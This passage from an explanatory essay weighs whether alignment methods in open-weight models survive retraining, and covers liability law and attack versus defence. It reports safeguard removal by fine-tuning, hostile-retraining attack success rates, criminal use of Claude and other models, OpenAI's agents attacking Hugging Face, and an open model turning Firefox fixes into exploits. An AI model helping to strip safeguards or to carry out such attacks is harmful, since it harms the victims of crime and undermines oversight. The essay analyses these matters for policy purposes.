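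Filtering is less helpful for alignment, which concerns what a model tends to do more than what it knows. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It is also unclear how well filtering works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Some recent work suggests that good tendencies can last too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) devoted 5% of one stage of training to rewarding traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction in conversations. They then trained the model to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers deteriorated nearly as much as those of a comparison model. But on three broader alignment tests, its scores fell by an average of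 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36.

Jagadeesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The comparison model had skipped that whole stage of training, so the ordinary part of the stage might explain the difference. They also tried only one kind of harmful retraining. The method does seem to leave the model about as useful to customers. In a fairer comparison, with equal computing, the model trained on the new conversations solved 30.5% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 23.4% for the other model. It also refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%, which might annoy some customers.

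Two other projects applied their methods earlier, in the first stage of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the benefits lasted through further harmless training. The method in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) worked well as long as the provider controlled later training and use. After hostile retraining, attacks on the model succeeded 7% of the time when the provider had that control and 79.5% when it didn't. Without the provider's control, even harmless retraining raised the rate from zero to about 21%.

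An alignment method may withstand ordinary adaptation of a model long before it can withstand deliberate attempts to remove it. That would help a good deal with hobbyists but much less with criminals.

### Hobbyists

Hobbyists can't train a frontier model, which takes many thousands of specialised chips. But they can adapt a smaller model and run it at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance the best AI had reached a year or less earlier.

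Customers and insurers can't make a hobbyist use an alignment method. But most hobbyists start with a model someone else published, and those who don't alter it would keep any alignment method the publisher built in.

Others might damage the method by accident. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined an effect in which narrow retraining makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The effect appeared consistently in GPT-4o but in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and mostly in the largest ones. Stopping the retraining a little earlier usually prevented it. Publishers could reduce such accidents by providing better instructions and a simple test to run after retraining, since a hobbyist who wants a working model has no reason to ignore them.

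Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove their safeguards. Many of these people probably just want franker answers or darker fiction. But once they share a retrained model, people with worse aims can use it without having to retrain one themselves, and so can the reckless experimenters in Byrnes's objection.

### Criminals

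Many of the best-documented criminal uses of AI involve ordinary commercial services. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than \$500,000. That November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers and state propagandists.

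Police have also found evidence of criminals using commercial chatbots. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion. Often the public never learns which tool a criminal used. In 2024 Hong Kong police described how fraudsters had imitated a company's executives on a video call and obtained about \$25 million, but the published accounts don't identify the software.

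According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Some criminals use both open-weight and commercial models. The security company Cato Networks reported in 2025 that one chatbot sold as WormGPT ran on xAI's commercial Grok service, while another ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral.

We can't tell from these reports what share of criminals use commercial services, because Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own logs, but nobody keeps a central record of what people do with models on private computers. Many criminals clearly use commercial services, but many more may use open models than the reports suggest.

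A criminal who uses a commercial service risks being caught in exchange for a better model and less trouble. That trade becomes less attractive as open models improve, and open models can also be cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. If all commercial developers adopted a method that made their models reliably refuse to help with crime, some criminals would give up and others would switch to open models.

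Criminals, like armies, would probably try to remove a model's refusals but keep it obedient, because a thief still needs the AI to send the money to the right account. Criminals are therefore a greater danger for misusing AI than for losing control of it, though some may not care what else their agents do.

### Who can be sued

Publishers of open models usually disclaim responsibility. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, supplies the material "as is" and rejects liability for any damage. Like a commercial developer's contract, the disclaimer binds the person who accepts the licence but not a stranger whom the model harms.

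The stranger faces a different obstacle if somebody altered the model first. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker hurt his hand when it went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the altered design, even if the alteration was foreseeable. A publisher could make the same argument if somebody had removed a model's safeguards.

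The argument wouldn't work everywhere. Some states hold a manufacturer responsible for alterations it should have expected, and a publisher should expect people to remove safeguards from open models. Even in New York, *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a safety device. A warning wouldn't deter a criminal, though. If an alignment method that resisted removal existed, courts might become more willing to blame a publisher that hadn't used it.

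The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the defects. A volunteer who posts a model would probably be exempt. Amazon would have trouble arguing that its release of Ergo's weights wasn't commercial, because it also sells access to the model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially can become liable as its manufacturer.

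The EU's AI Act, which regulates developers but doesn't compensate victims, also excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not the most powerful ones. It generally identifies those by whether their training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and their publishers must assess and reduce serious risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, a threshold hardly any hobbyist will ever reach.

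In practice, the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous and is likely to be unable to pay damages, and the publisher may be abroad, beyond the court's reach. Casper and colleagues add that open models often go through several rounds of modification in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who caused a fault. A victim's best hope of compensation is often a business that used the model and can afford to pay.

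### The case for open release

Open models also have large benefits. AISI notes that a hospital or a bank can run one without sending data to the developer, and can rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study an open model's internals, which some safety work requires. Casper and colleagues cite independent research on DeepSeek R1 as an example, and add that open release spreads power more widely.

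Open weights could even help make an alignment method standard. Anyone with the skill could check whether an open model's developer used the method properly, while buyers of a closed model depend on the developer, or on an evaluator the developer lets in, to confirm it. Releasing the method along with the weights would also make it hard for anyone to keep the method a trade secret.

Defenders can also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

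### Attack and defence

Optimists' stronger reply is that the leading developers' models will be both aligned and more capable than anything a criminal can download. AISI describes open models' lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before open models can be used to exploit them. If every leading developer adopted a proven method, a few holdouts with weaker models might do only limited damage. The large gap on Amazon's private tests gives this argument some support.

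But the lag only delays when everyone gets access to a dangerous ability, and defenders may not be ready by then. Suppose 100,000 companies use a program with a serious flaw, and AI helps 99% of them fix it within six months. When open models can exploit the flaw, criminals will still have 1,000 targets.

Security fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for about \$1,000 per release. Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws, so a more capable defensive AI would have helped only by getting the updates to users sooner.

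Biology may favour attackers even more. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Most of that time went on testing and manufacturing, which a better AI model might speed up far less than it speeds up design.
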